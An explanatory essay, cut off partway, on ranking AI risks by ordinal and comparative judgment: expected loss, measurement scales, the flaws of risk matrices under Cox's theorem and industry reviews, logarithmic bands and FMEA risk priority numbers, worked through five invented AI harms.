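# Ranking AI Risks Without Numbers by Ordinal and Comparative Judgment

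## What does it mean to rank AI risks without numbers?

Ranking AI risks means putting the harms that AI might cause in order of priority, so that a company, a regulator or a hospital knows which to deal with first. These harms vary widely. Chatbots give people wrong advice, fraudsters clone voices, and some experts worry that AI could help someone release a pandemic agent. The textbook way to rank harms is to estimate how probable each one is and how much damage it would do. For many AI risks, nobody has estimates that others trust, so people fall back on judgment. They sort risks into categories such as "high" and "low", ask which of two risks is worse, score each risk on several criteria, or ask a panel of experts.

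"Without numbers" is a loose label, since most of these methods use numbers somewhere, such as a severity of 4 out of 5 or a score of 62. But they don't produce quantities that have meaning outside the exercise, such as probabilities, deaths or dollars. The risk analyst Paté-Cornell makes a similar distinction between qualitative assessments, which describe risks with adjectives or judge one risk to be bigger than another, and quantitative ones, which compute the probabilities and consequences of the ways a system can fail.

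### Risk, expected loss and five invented examples

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). Likelihood is the probability of a harm over a stated period. The period matters because a harm with a one-in-ten chance each year has about a 65% chance of happening at least once in ten years. Severity is how bad the harm is if it happens.

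That definition doesn't specify how to combine the two, but the usual method is to multiply them. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an engineering textbook, multiplies an event's probability per year by its damage in money to get an expected value, or expected loss, in euros per year. The table shows this calculation for five invented risks with made-up figures.

| Risk | Probability in a year | Loss if it happens ($ million) | Expected loss ($ million a year) |
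|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong advice from a benefits chatbot | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| B: voice-clone fraud | 0.5 | 20 | 10 |
| C: AI-aided attack on a hospital network | 0.1 | 400 | 40 |
| D: discriminatory hiring tool | 0.65 | 12 | 7.8 |
| E: AI-aided release of a pandemic agent | 0.0005 | 1,000,000 | 500 |

By expected loss, the order from worst to mildest is E, C, B, D, A. E ranks first by a large margin, but C would rank above it if E's true probability were less than a twelfth of the stated one.

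In these figures, as is often the case in real lists of risks, the likelier a harm is, the less damage it does, so the order by likelihood (A, D, B, C, E) is the reverse of the order by severity. Someone who knew only those two orders could not work out the order by expected loss, because any of the 120 orders of the five risks would still be possible. Any method that starts from "more likely" and "more severe" has to add something else to get an answer, and much of the trouble with such methods comes from what they add.

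Expected loss is itself a disputed measure of risk. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, which risk analysts still build on, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) described a risk as a set of triplets, each containing a scenario, its probability and its consequence. They called "probability times consequence" a misleading definition because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent small loss. They thought a single number could not capture risk and wanted at least a curve showing, for every size of loss, the probability of losing more. For example, a harm that cost $500 million every year without fail would have the same expected loss as E in the table. A government could budget for that harm, whereas E would cost it a trillion dollars at once. Many people would pay more to eliminate E, even if they had calculated both expected losses correctly.

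Fairness to victims can also change the order. B has a higher expected loss than D, but D's victims are job applicants whom a machine rejects because of, say, their sex or ethnicity. Someone who thinks this is worse than the theft of an equal sum can rank D above B without disputing the figures. It also matters whether the harm can be undone, as when a bank refunds a fraud victim, or is permanent, as with the release of a pathogen. The AI Act's list of "serious incidents" fits this approach, since it includes irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, with no monetary threshold for either.

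So the order E, C, B, D, A is a benchmark, which readers may reject if they give reasons. If a method returns a different order, someone should be able to name the value judgment that caused the difference. Otherwise, the method has probably lost information.

### The arithmetic that each scale allows

The kind of scale behind a rating determines how it can be used. The standard account, *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), defines measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and sorts scales by what the rules preserve. A nominal scale, such as the numbers on football shirts, only tells things apart. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, gives an order but not the size of the gaps. An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length,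 has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. Interval and ratio scales are both cardinal. Probabilities and dollars are on ratio scales, so one can say that E's expected loss is 12.5 times C's.

For Stevens, a statistic suits a scale if it remains valid under every relabelling the scale permits. An ordinal scale permits any relabelling that keeps the order. Suppose three judges rate severity from 1 to 5. All three give the hiring tool a 3, and they give the hospital attack 2, 2 and 4. The hiring tool has the higher mean, 3 against 2.67. If the five levels are renamed 1, 2, 3, 10 and 100, the hospital attack has the higher mean, 4.67 against 3, though no judge has changed an opinion. The medians are still 3 for the hiring tool and 2 for the hospital attack. Medians and percentiles are therefore suitable for ordinal scales, but means are not.

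Stevens did not want to ban such means. He said they lead to fruitful results in many cases, but go wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. Statisticians have objected to treating his whole scheme as a set of rules. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complained that people who used it to design statistical software were ignoring old criticisms and decades of work on data analysis. For AI risks, this dispute matters less than the size of the steps, which are huge. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had experts rate severity on a five-level scale, where a "substantial" financial loss runs from $1 million to $100 million and a "severe" one from $100 million to $10 billion. Two risks, AI with dangerous capabilities and competitive races between developers, had the same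 mean severity, 3.49, but the experts gave the first a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm within five years and the second 16.6%.

### Four families of method

A risk matrix is a grid in which judges place each risk in a likelihood category and a severity category. The cell where the two meet has a priority level or a colour.

In pairwise comparison, a judge decides which risk is worse in each of many pairs, without sorting the risks into categories. Counting the judgments or fitting a statistical model to them then produces a ranking.

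In multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), judges score each risk separately on several criteria, such as deaths, money lost and unfairness, and only then weight the criteria and combine the scores.

Structured expert ranking is a way to collect a group's judgments without letting the loudest member decide. The best-known version is the Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously in rounds, see one another's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study of 24 AI risks with 272 experts. The different types of ranking method can be combined. For example, a Delphi panel can fill in a matrix.

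### Why people avoid numbers

An insurer can calculate the yearly rate of house fires from its records, but no such records exist for most AI harms. The survey *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives loss of control over AI as a case where relevant historical data are missing.

Kaplan and Garrick answered this long before modern AI. They used "frequency" for what repeated trials show and "probability" for a degree of belief. On that reading, probability is what people need when data are scarce. Their method starts from comparison. They took it as an axiom that, given two meaningful statements, a person can say which is more likely or that they are equally likely. Then they imagined a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Anyone who thinks an event is as likely as drawing a coupon numbered 632 or less has given it a probability of 0.632. In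 the same way, a judge who thinks a pandemic release this year is as likely as drawing one marked coupon from 2,000 has arrived at E's probability of 0.0005.

This shows that anybody who can make the comparisons can produce a number, but not that the number is any good. A judge may be unable to tell a chance of one coupon in 2,000 from one in 200,000. Over that range, E's expected loss falls from $500 million to $5 million, and its rank falls from first to fourth. But that judge is no better able to rank E against D by expected loss, because giving up the number does not remove the judge's ignorance of how likely E is.

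False precision is a separate worry. Ziosi and colleagues note that quantitative scores are easy to compare and add up, but can mislead by hiding uncertainty, especially when people use them to compare different domains or allocate resources. The 21.5% from the Delphi study is an example. Its 95% interval, 16.9 to 26.4, describes how precisely the study estimated the panel's average opinion, though it looks like a statement about the world. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. Still, the natural remedy for a figure that is too precise is a wider numerical range, since "high" is also a range, but one with unstated ends.

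AI risks also lack a common unit. Ziosi and colleagues list economic losses, physical harm, diffuse damage to society and violations of rights, and say these may seem incommensurable. They also doubt that words solve the problem, since discrimination and human-rights harms are hard to capture even in qualitative estimates. The Delphi study had a similar problem with one of its 24 risks, the welfare of AI systems, because none of the ten kinds of harm on its severity scale applied to them. The researchers told experts to adapt the human-rights column, and several experts said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question more than a view of the risk.

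The last reason is the belief that people compare better than they estimate, which has experimental support. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, with 100 people on each. The researchers randomly assigned each person to either give numbers (how far apart are these two cities?) or pick the larger of two. They then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted errors. On city distances, people who compared were wrong 17% of the time and people who estimated were wrong 46% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. Comparing produced fewer errors on all five tasks that had known answers, though the gap was small for counting spelling mistakes (40% against 46%). It was also faster, with a median time of 84 seconds on the distance task against 305 for estimating.

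Each comparison carries less information, however, so Shah and colleagues conclude that comparing gives better final estimates only when its error rate is low enough, and they advise testing this first on items with known answers. Hardly any such items exist for AI risks, and none of the seven tasks involved risks. A person comparing two ages can look at both faces, but a one-in-2,000 pandemic can't be observed that way. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) was written with judgments such as image quality in mind, but its warning that direct rating is particularly difficult when items differ substantially from each other also applies to AI risks.

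### Categories often hide numbers

The standard reply to all four reasons is that people who sort risks into categories are using numbers without examining them. The Delphi scale supports this reply because it defines its categories with numbers. "Substantial" covers 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of up to $100 million, and "catastrophic" starts at more than a million deaths or $100 billion. These figures imply an exchange rate of about $1 million per casualty at the top of "substantial" and $100,000 per death at the threshold of "catastrophic". Probably no one chose those rates. Saeri and colleagues concede that the anchors may not match across kinds of harm, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

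The reply is weaker against a bare order. Suppose a judge accepts expected loss as the goal and ranks the hospital attack above voice-clone fraud. The attack would cause 20 times the loss, so the judge is committed only to thinking it is more than a twentieth as likely as the fraud. That is still a claim about numbers, but it is much weaker than "10% a year", and people who could never defend the 10% may be able to defend it. This seems to be the best argument for ranking. It works where risks are far apart and fails where they are close, as B and D are.

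### Rating in words is current practice

International risk standards accept qualitative as well as quantitative measures, according to Ziosi and colleagues, and so do EU rules for the largest AI developers. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter covers "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, and its drafters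 assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

Measure 3.4, in the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, using at least state-of-the-art methods. The estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, and companies may express it as a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate format. The examples include a one-word score ("moderate" or "critical"), a pair of words ("probability: unlikely" with "impact: high"), and a percentage range with a range of damage in euros.

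A company can therefore meet the format requirement by reporting the risk that its model helps someone build a biological weapon as "moderate". It must then judge whether that risk is acceptable, normally by comparing it with tiers it has defined itself. Ziosi and colleagues point out that specific guidance is lacking on how to present such estimates usefully and with honesty about uncertainty. Two companies could both write "moderate" and mean probabilities a hundred times apart, and a regulator who saw only the word could not detect the difference.

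### Four tests for a ranking method

One test of a ranking is its validity, or how closely it matches what it is meant to measure. For the five invented risks, that is the benchmark or another order that someone has argued for. Real AI risks have no known correct order, so most evidence on validity has to come from simulations, older risk fields and tasks with known answers.

Reliability is the extent to which other judges, or the same judges on another day, give the same ranking. A panel can be perfectly reliable and still wrong, for instance if it always puts voice-clone fraud first because all its members have received a call like that. Resistance to manipulation is how hard it is for people with a stake in the result, such as a company whose product is on the list, to move a risk up or down by choosing the categories, the weights or the risks it is compared with.

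People most often skip the test of whether a ranking is useful for the decision. A bare order is enough to choose which risk a team should investigate first, but not to decide whether a hospital should spend $5 million a year on network security. With C's loss at $400 million, that spending pays for itself if it cuts the yearly probability of an attack by more than 1.25 percentage points, and no ranking shows whether it does.

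## How does a risk matrix order risks, and how often is it wrong?

The risk matrix is probably the most common way to rank risks by category, and oil companies, health services and governments all use it. Its designer chooses where each band of likelihood or severity begins and ends, and which colour each cell gets. Usually, red means someone must act, amber means someone should watch the risk and reduce it if possible, and green means the risk is acceptable.

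### Building a matrix for the five risks

Suppose the designer divides likelihood at 0.2 and 0.6 and severity at $10 million and $100 million, which gives nine cells. The diagonal from "likely but mild" to "unlikely but severe" is amber, the three cells above it are red, and the three below it are green. The five invented risks then fall into the cells as follows.

| | Loss below $10 million | Loss of $10–100 million | Loss above $100 million |
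|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood above 0.6 | Amber: A (benefits chatbot) | Red: D (hiring tool) | Red |
| Likelihood 0.2–0.6 | Green | Amber: B (voice-clone fraud) | Red |
| Likelihood below 0.2 | Green | Green | Amber: C (hospital attack), E (pandemic agent) |

D is red and the other four risks are amber, so the colours rank only the four pairs that include D, and the other six of the ten pairs tie. D and A are in the right order, because D has the higher expected loss ($7.8 million a year against $1.8 million). The other three ranked pairs are in the wrong order, because B, C and E all have higher expected losses than D. A team that started with the red risk would work first on D, the hiring tool, which is fourth of the five by expected loss.

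The ties are a case of range compression. E's expected loss is about 280 times A's, but both are amber. C and E share a cell, although E's loss is 2,500 times C's, because the top severity band has no upper limit. The three wrong pairs are misorderings. D is red because its likelihood of 0.65 and loss of $12 million each just clear a cut. E is amber even though its loss is 10,000 times the top severity cut, because how far a loss exceeds that cut doesn't affect the rating.

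Official matrices can also misorder ordinary hazards. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells an example that uses a US military safety standard. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the top frequency band. An ounce is a negligible spill, so the first leak rates "medium", and ten pounds is a marginal or critical one, so the second rates "high". But the first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

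### Cox's conditions and what they do to the colours

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox worked out how far a better choice of colours can fix this. He took risk to be likelihood times severity and looked for colourings that would agree with it. His argument, which Eight to Late explains in the blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, starts from three conditions.

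Weak consistency requires every risk in a red cell to be larger than every risk in a green cell. The matrix above fails this requirement. A risk with a likelihood of 0.19 and a loss of $90 million is green, but its expected loss of $17.1 million is more than twice that of D, which is red.

Between-ness requires that a small rise in both likelihood and severity never takes a risk straight from green to red. The matrix also violates this requirement, because some green and red cells touch at a corner. A risk with a likelihood of 0.59 and a loss of $9.9 million is green, and one with a likelihood of 0.61 and a loss of $10.1 million is red, though their expected losses are close, at $5.8 million and $6.2 million.

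Consistent colouring aims to give equal risks the same colour. No grid can do this for all its cells, so Cox required it only for the red and green ones. A cell is red if its risks are as large as those in other red cells and none are as small as those in a green cell. The reverse applies to green, and cells that hold a mixture are amber.

These conditions limit the colours because lines of equal risk slope downwards across the grid, while the borders between cells are horizontal and vertical. The lines slope downwards because likelihood has to fall as severity rises if expected loss is to stay the same. If a red cell and a green cell shared a border, the line through the middle of that border would cross both cells, so some green risks would lie above it and some red ones below it. Weak consistency forbids this, so red and green cells can't share a border. Cells in the bottom row and the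 left column reach down to a likelihood or a severity of zero. The line for a very small risk passes through all of them, including the green one in the corner, so none of them can be red.

Cox proved from the three conditions together that the left column and bottom row must be green, and that the second column from the left and the second row from the bottom can't contain red. A three-colour matrix with three rows and three columns then has only one possible colouring, with red in the top right cell, amber in the three cells touching it, and green in the rest. A matrix with four rows and four columns also has only one, with four red cells in the top right corner.

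On axes that run from 0 to 1 and are cut into equal thirds, this colouring does what Cox wanted, since no green risk exceeds 1/3 and no red risk is below 4/9. Amber separates the other two colours, but amber risks run from 1/9 to 2/3, so an amber risk can be smaller than a green one or larger than a red one.

For the five risks, Cox's colouring makes the ranking worse. A, C and E become green, and B and D become amber. Two pairs are now right (B and D above A), four are wrong and four tie, and the risk with by far the largest expected loss is in the "acceptable" category. The theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that both axes have an upper end, and the severity axis has none. The bottom right cell therefore holds expected losses from almost nothing to E's $500 million and beyond, while the red cell starts at $60 million. By Cox's own definition, a cell with that mixture can't be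 green. Anyone who copies the colouring without checking where the bands end may lose the theorem's guarantee.

### How often random pairs come out right

Cox found that typical matrices can "correctly and unambiguously" compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. That figure is the share of pairs a matrix is guaranteed to rank correctly, not an error rate, although people often quote it as if matrices were wrong 90% of the time.

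In the equal-thirds matrix, five of the nine cells are green and one is red. If likelihood and severity are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the Eight to Late post assumes when it discusses ranking errors, the chance that a random pair has one green risk and one red risk is 2 × 5/9 × 1/9, or about 12%. The colours guarantee the right order only for those pairs, but they also usually give the right order for pairs that combine a green risk with an amber one. Overall, the colours put about 56% of pairs in the right order and about 1% in the wrong order, and 43% tie.

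A risk matrix becomes misleading when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that likelier harms tend to be milder. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains the small example Cox used to show this. Each axis has two bands, low and high. A risk that is low on both axes is rated low, and a risk that is high on only one is rated medium. For every risk in the example, likelihood and severity add up to the same number.

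Suppose that number is 0.75 and both axes are cut at 0.5. A risk with a severity of 0.4 and a likelihood of 0.35 is low on both axes, so the matrix rates it low, and the product is 0.14. A risk with a severity of 0.1 and a likelihood of 0.65 is rated medium, but its product is only 0.065. The matrix makes the same mistake with every pair of one low and one medium risk, so whenever it ranks one risk above another, the order is wrong. A coin flip would order half of these pairs correctly, which is why Cox called matrices in this situation "worse than useless".

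The five AI risks also show an extreme form of this pattern. The first matrix ordered one of its four decided pairs correctly, while random guessing would average two. Vatanpour and colleagues expect negative correlation in many if not most uses of the matrix, because people have already worked to make the worst hazards rare.

They also tested how much misordering matters with real data on 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood. They took frequencies from Canadian reports for 1987 to 1996 and rated severity with criteria from Britain's National Health Service. Likelihood and severity had a correlation of −0.81, the kind of negative correlation Cox had warned about, but the matrix misordered none of the 12. Epstein-Barr virus, rated amber, had a calculated risk of 90, and no green risk exceeded 3. Range compression was severe, however, because green covered risks from 0.003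 to 3, a thousandfold difference. Misordering appeared only when they added invented infections that fitted the trend in the data. They concluded that the problem was real but limited in practice, and that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them.

This test was easier for the matrix than ranking AI risks would be, for two reasons. The researchers had no independent measure of severity, so they calculated risk using the same value for every infection judged to be in the same severity category. The test therefore could not detect errors that arose because one infection was much worse than others in its category. The researchers also used bands in which each step was ten times the last, and the results depend heavily on the choice of bands.

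### Thirty matrices from the oil industry

Cox's results are mathematical, so they don't show whether professionals design their matrices with care. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel checked this for oil and gas in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*. They searched a database of petroleum engineering papers for "risk matrix" and "risk matrices" and got 527 results. They dropped 120 papers from before 2000, then kept the 68 that both promoted the matrix as a best practice and showed one. Removing papers that repeated the same example left 30. This sample shows what the industry's published advice looks like, but not how engineers use matrices day to day.

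All 30 papers used risk matrices that broke at least one of Cox's conditions. In eight of the papers, a risk in a red cell could have a lower expected loss than one in an amber cell.

Thomas and colleagues also described three flaws that they had not seen reported before. The first is that the ranking can depend on whether high numbers stand for worse or milder risks. Many users number the likelihood and severity bands and multiply the two numbers to get a score, a practice that has other problems too. High numbers meant worse risks in 25 of the papers and milder ones in five. Thomas and colleagues tried both on a published drilling example with three possible outcomes: a severe loss of drilling fluid (a 40% chance, costing $1–5 million), a well-control problem (10%, $5–20 million) and a blowout (5%, more than $20 million). When high numbers meant worse risks, the fluid loss ranked first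 and the blowout last. With the numbering reversed, the blowout ranked first.

The same thing happens to the AI risks. With the bands numbered from 1 to 3 and 3 as the worst, D scores 6, B (voice-clone fraud) scores 4, and A, C and E score 3 each, so B ranks second. If 1 is the worst instead, the lowest score marks the worst risk. D then scores 2, A, C and E still score 3, and B still scores 4, so B ranks last even though the judgments about it are the same.

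A risk matrix's ranking also depends on where the band boundaries are drawn. Thomas and colleagues made each likelihood band a fixed multiple of the one below and varied the multiple. At 2.15 the well-control problem ranked first. At 2.20 it ranked last, and at 2.25 the fluid loss ranked first and the blowout last. There is no principled reason to choose 2.20 over 2.15. In the AI matrix, moving the upper likelihood cut from 0.6 to 0.7 turns D amber, and all ten pairs tie. Someone could choose boundaries to get the result they want, but the ranking is unstable even when everyone is honest.

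The last flaw is that the scores distort the distances between risks. Thomas and colleagues measure this with the "lie factor", a term borrowed from the study of misleading graphs. It is the proportional change in the real quantity divided by the proportional change in its score, so an accurate scale has a lie factor of 1. From B to C the loss rises from $20 million to $400 million, an increase of 1,900%, while the severity number rises from 2 to 3, an increase of 50%, so the lie factor is 38. The review reports average lie factors for nine of the papers, and all nine exceeded 1 on at least one axis. One reached 5,935 on its likelihood axis.

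The review also reported that people avoided the ends of the scale. In six papers with more than 15 outcomes each, 83% of likelihood ratings and 52% of severity ratings fell in the middle categories. This is limited evidence of avoidance, because an even spread would put 60% of ratings in the middle if that means three of five categories, and a list of ordinary drilling problems may not contain many extremes.

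Thomas and colleagues knew of no published study showing that matrices improve decisions, and they want the industry to replace them with formal decision analysis. They acknowledge in a footnote that a matrix may be better than doing nothing, since any method that gets people to discuss the risks helps. Their review examined published diagrams and did not follow any decision to its outcome, so it shows that the rankings are arbitrary but not how much harm they caused.

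### What people see when they read a matrix

Even a sound matrix is hard to read because of its scales. The bands in most matrices grow by multiplication, so a step from 4 to 5 is a much bigger change than a step from 1 to 2. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, tested whether members of the public notice this. They used the UK's National Risk Register, a government list of threats to the country, as their model. Its five likelihood bands run from below 0.2% to above 25%, and each covers probabilities five times those of the band before it.

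Their first experiment randomly assigned 1,426 people, chosen to match the UK population by age and sex, to see invented flood risks in one of four formats: a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix with cells that grew larger towards the top right, or a short text. Everyone answered 18 questions that required comparing risks, such as which of two risks had the larger cut in likelihood. The average scores were 7.6 for the standard matrix, 7.2 for the square cells, 7.75 for the growing cells and 7.2 for the text. Only the growing cells beat the text by a statistically significant margin, and the gain was small. People did much better on look-up questions, with averages between 6.5 and 6.8 out of 8, so they could find a risk on the grid but had trouble judging how far apart two risks were.

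The second experiment tested two sets of labels on 1,273 new people. Some saw the bands numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125, 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times the one before. The average score was 7.6 with the 1-to-5 labels and 10.4 with the 1-to-625 labels. Part of that gain might have come from questions that people could answer by reading the labels, such as how many times likelier one risk was than another, but the effect remained large without those questions. Growing cells again made little difference. Putting the key on the axes seemed to help people who read a matrix but hurt those who read the text.

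This simple change produced clear results, though even the better group got only 58% of the questions right. The participants were mostly new to matrices, looked at only one or two risks at a time, and had no stake in the answer. Professional risk managers might do better, or they might be so used to the 1-to-5 scale that new labels would slow them down.

Colour adds a further problem. In *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, Sutherland and Protopopescu report that people favoured actions that moved a risk from one colour to another, and that the most numerate people were the most likely to do so. They advise leaving colour out when the aim is to inform. Cutting the likelihood of D, the hiring tool, from 0.65 to 0.59 would turn it from red to amber and save $0.72 million a year in expected losses. Halving the probability of E, the pandemic release, would save $250 million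 a year but leave it in the same cell.

### Whether expected loss is the right test

The errors so far count as errors only if expected loss gives the right order. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) points out that likelihood and severity leave out how the decision maker feels about the outcomes, and that the colours add this implicitly. A defender of the matrix could therefore say that D's red cell reflects a preference rather than a mistake.

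The matrix's decisions do fit a coherent set of values. Wall cites research in which people's dislike of a loss grows more slowly than the loss itself, roughly as the loss raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.8. With a power of 0.5, the order of the five risks becomes D, B, C, A, E, and the matrix is right about all four pairs that it decides. But anyone who holds these values must think that a trillion-dollar pandemic is only a thousand times as bad as a $1 million loss, whereas most people who worry about pandemics give a huge disaster extra weight. Once the power rises above about 0.63, E overtakes D. Wall also criticises the matrix, arguing that its colours are meaningless unless the decision maker has chosen them.

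### Use as a first screen or a display

Practitioners often reply that critics ask too much of risk matrices. Talbot (2017), a consultant who has helped to build software for making matrices, argues this in *What's right with risk matrices?* He accepts all of Cox's points but argues that most of them matter only when people use a matrix alone. In his view, a matrix is for starting a discussion, showing busy managers where the risks lie and picking out those that need attention first. Whether a risk ranks third or fourth then hardly matters, and managers decide where to spend money by separately comparing costs and benefits.

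This is a reasonable account of how a careful team works, but the approach would still fail on the five risks. If only red risks pass the screen, the team looks at D and drops the pandemic and the hospital attack. If amber risks pass too, all five go through and the screen removes nothing. A screen can tie risks or let small ones through and still be useful, but it must not drop the largest ones, and the red-and-amber screen at least meets that standard. Talbot also recommends rating the worst "credible" scenario, and a panel could easily decide that a one-in-2,000 event isn't credible and leave E off the grid.

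The matrix works better as a display than as a ranking. It shows that A is frequent and mild and that C is rare and severe, which a single ranked list would hide. It works best if the designer plots each risk as a point on continuous scales, so that C and E no longer overlap.

Another reply, from a reader of the Eight to Late post who worked on crewed spaceflight, is that likelihood and severity are both probability distributions, so multiplying two single numbers is wrong from the start. An attack on a hospital network might cost $5 million or $400 million, and choosing one cell ignores the rest of that range.

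*Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025), from Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, describes a matrix in which a weather forecaster fills in every severity column. The warning level is the highest one that results. The columns are nested, so "moderate" covers moderate or worse. Without nesting, a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain would trigger no warning, because each figure is below the 10% threshold, while an 11% chance of moderate rain and nothing worse would trigger one. With nesting, the first forecast counts as a 27% chance of moderate rain or worse, so it triggers a warning.

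The design also comes with a scoring rule that rewards forecasters for accurate probabilities. A weather service can use it to check how good its warnings are, because it learns within a day whether rain fell. For a risk with a yearly probability of one in 2,000, feedback would take a very long time. The design would also leave C and E at the lowest level, because it always gives the bottom row that level. They would leave that row only if their likelihoods reached the lowest threshold, which for E would have to be set at 0.0005 or below.

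### Logarithmic bands

The strongest defence of the risk matrix is to make its bands logarithmic, so that each is a fixed multiple of the one before, such as ten times. If both axes use the same multiple, one step down in likelihood cancels one step up in severity, and all the cells on a diagonal hold risks of similar size. Adding the two band numbers then ranks risks roughly as multiplying likelihood by severity would.

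Suppose likelihood band 5 runs from 0.1 to 1, band 4 from 0.01 to 0.1, and so on down to band 1, which holds everything below 0.0001. Severity band 1 is below $10 million, band 2 runs from $10 million to $100 million, and so on up to band 7, which starts at $1 trillion.

| Risk | Likelihood band | Severity band | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| E: pandemic agent | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| C: hospital attack | 5 | 3 | 8 |
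| B: voice-clone fraud | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| D: hiring tool | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| A: benefits chatbot | 5 | 1 | 6 |

The matrix now orders nine of the ten pairs correctly and ties the other, B and D, whose expected losses are close. Before, it ordered one pair correctly and three incorrectly. The improvement comes entirely from the choice of bands.

Cox's theorem doesn't rule this out, because his proof that the bottom row can't be red relies on that row reaching down to zero, and a logarithmic band such as 0.0001 to 0.001 starts above zero. Some misordering is still possible, because each cell covers a hundredfold range of expected loss. Cells with a sum of 7 run from $1 million to $100 million, which overlaps with the range of $10 million to $1 billion for cells with a sum of 8. Cells with a sum of 9 start at $100 million, so if no band is open-ended, two risks whose sums differ by 2 or more are always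 in the right order.

Open-ended bands can undo much of this. If the severity scale stops at band 5, which covers everything above $10 billion, E's sum falls to 7. E then ties with voice-clone fraud and the hiring tool and ranks below the hospital attack, so six pairs are ranked correctly, one is wrong and three are tied. Real scales for AI risk also have open-ended bands. For example, the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues set no upper limit on its top severity level.

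Logarithmic bands also require the judge to know roughly what order of magnitude a probability is. Someone who can't tell one in 2,000 from one in 200,000 might put E in likelihood band 1 instead of 2, and the pandemic would then tie with the hospital attack.

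## What happens when ordinal scores are multiplied or averaged?

Adding band numbers works on a logarithmic matrix because each step multiplies probability or loss by the same factor. Most scoring systems lack this fixed ratio between steps. Their designers number the categories 1, 2 and 3 to show their order, then multiply or average the numbers as if they were quantities.

In the three-by-three matrix, D, the hiring tool, scored 6 (likelihood 3 × severity 2), and C, the hospital attack, scored 3 (1 × 3). If the designer relabels the severity bands 1, 2 and 10, their order and everyone's judgments stay the same, but C now scores 10 while D still scores 6, which reverses their ranking. Averages can reverse in the same way, as the three judges' mean ratings of these two risks did under new labels.

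*Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again* quotes Roberts's measurement-theory definition of a meaningful statement, which goes back to work by Suppes in 1959. A statement is meaningful if it stays true, or stays false, under every permitted change of scale. For ordinal ratings, any relabelling that keeps their order is permitted. "D's product is larger than C's" fails this test, but "D's product is larger than B's" passes because D is in a higher likelihood band than B (voice-clone fraud) and in the same severity band. Of the ten pairs among the five risks, only D against B and D against A keep the same order under every relabelling.

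The test applies to statements about a number. Adams, Fagot and Robinson, in *A Theory of Appropriate Statistics*, proposed calling a statistic appropriate only relative to particular statements about it. This helps with the old argument over averaging ratings. *Measured Inference* describes "libertarians" who point out that two groups with different average ratings must have different distributions of ratings. That is correct, and it is enough for a researcher who only wants to detect a difference. But a ranking also has to show which group is worse, and relabelling the scale can change which group has the higher average.

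### The risk priority number

Engineers have argued about this problem for decades because of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team lists the ways a product or process could fail and decides which to fix first. The idea dates from 1949, and Ford brought it to car making in the 1970s, according to *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022). The team rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often its cause arises) and detection (how likely checks are to miss it). Multiplying the three ratings gives the risk priority number (RPN), which runs from 1 to 1,000.

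Multiplication makes sense in principle, because the probability of a failure, times the probability that nobody catches it, times the harm if it gets through, is an expected loss. But this works only if the ratings are proportional to those quantities, and they aren't. Krisper notes that the severity scale puts annoyances, lost functions and safety failures on one list. A rating of 10 means a threat to life and a rating of 2 means a defect that customers barely notice, so the threat to life counts five times as much in the RPN.

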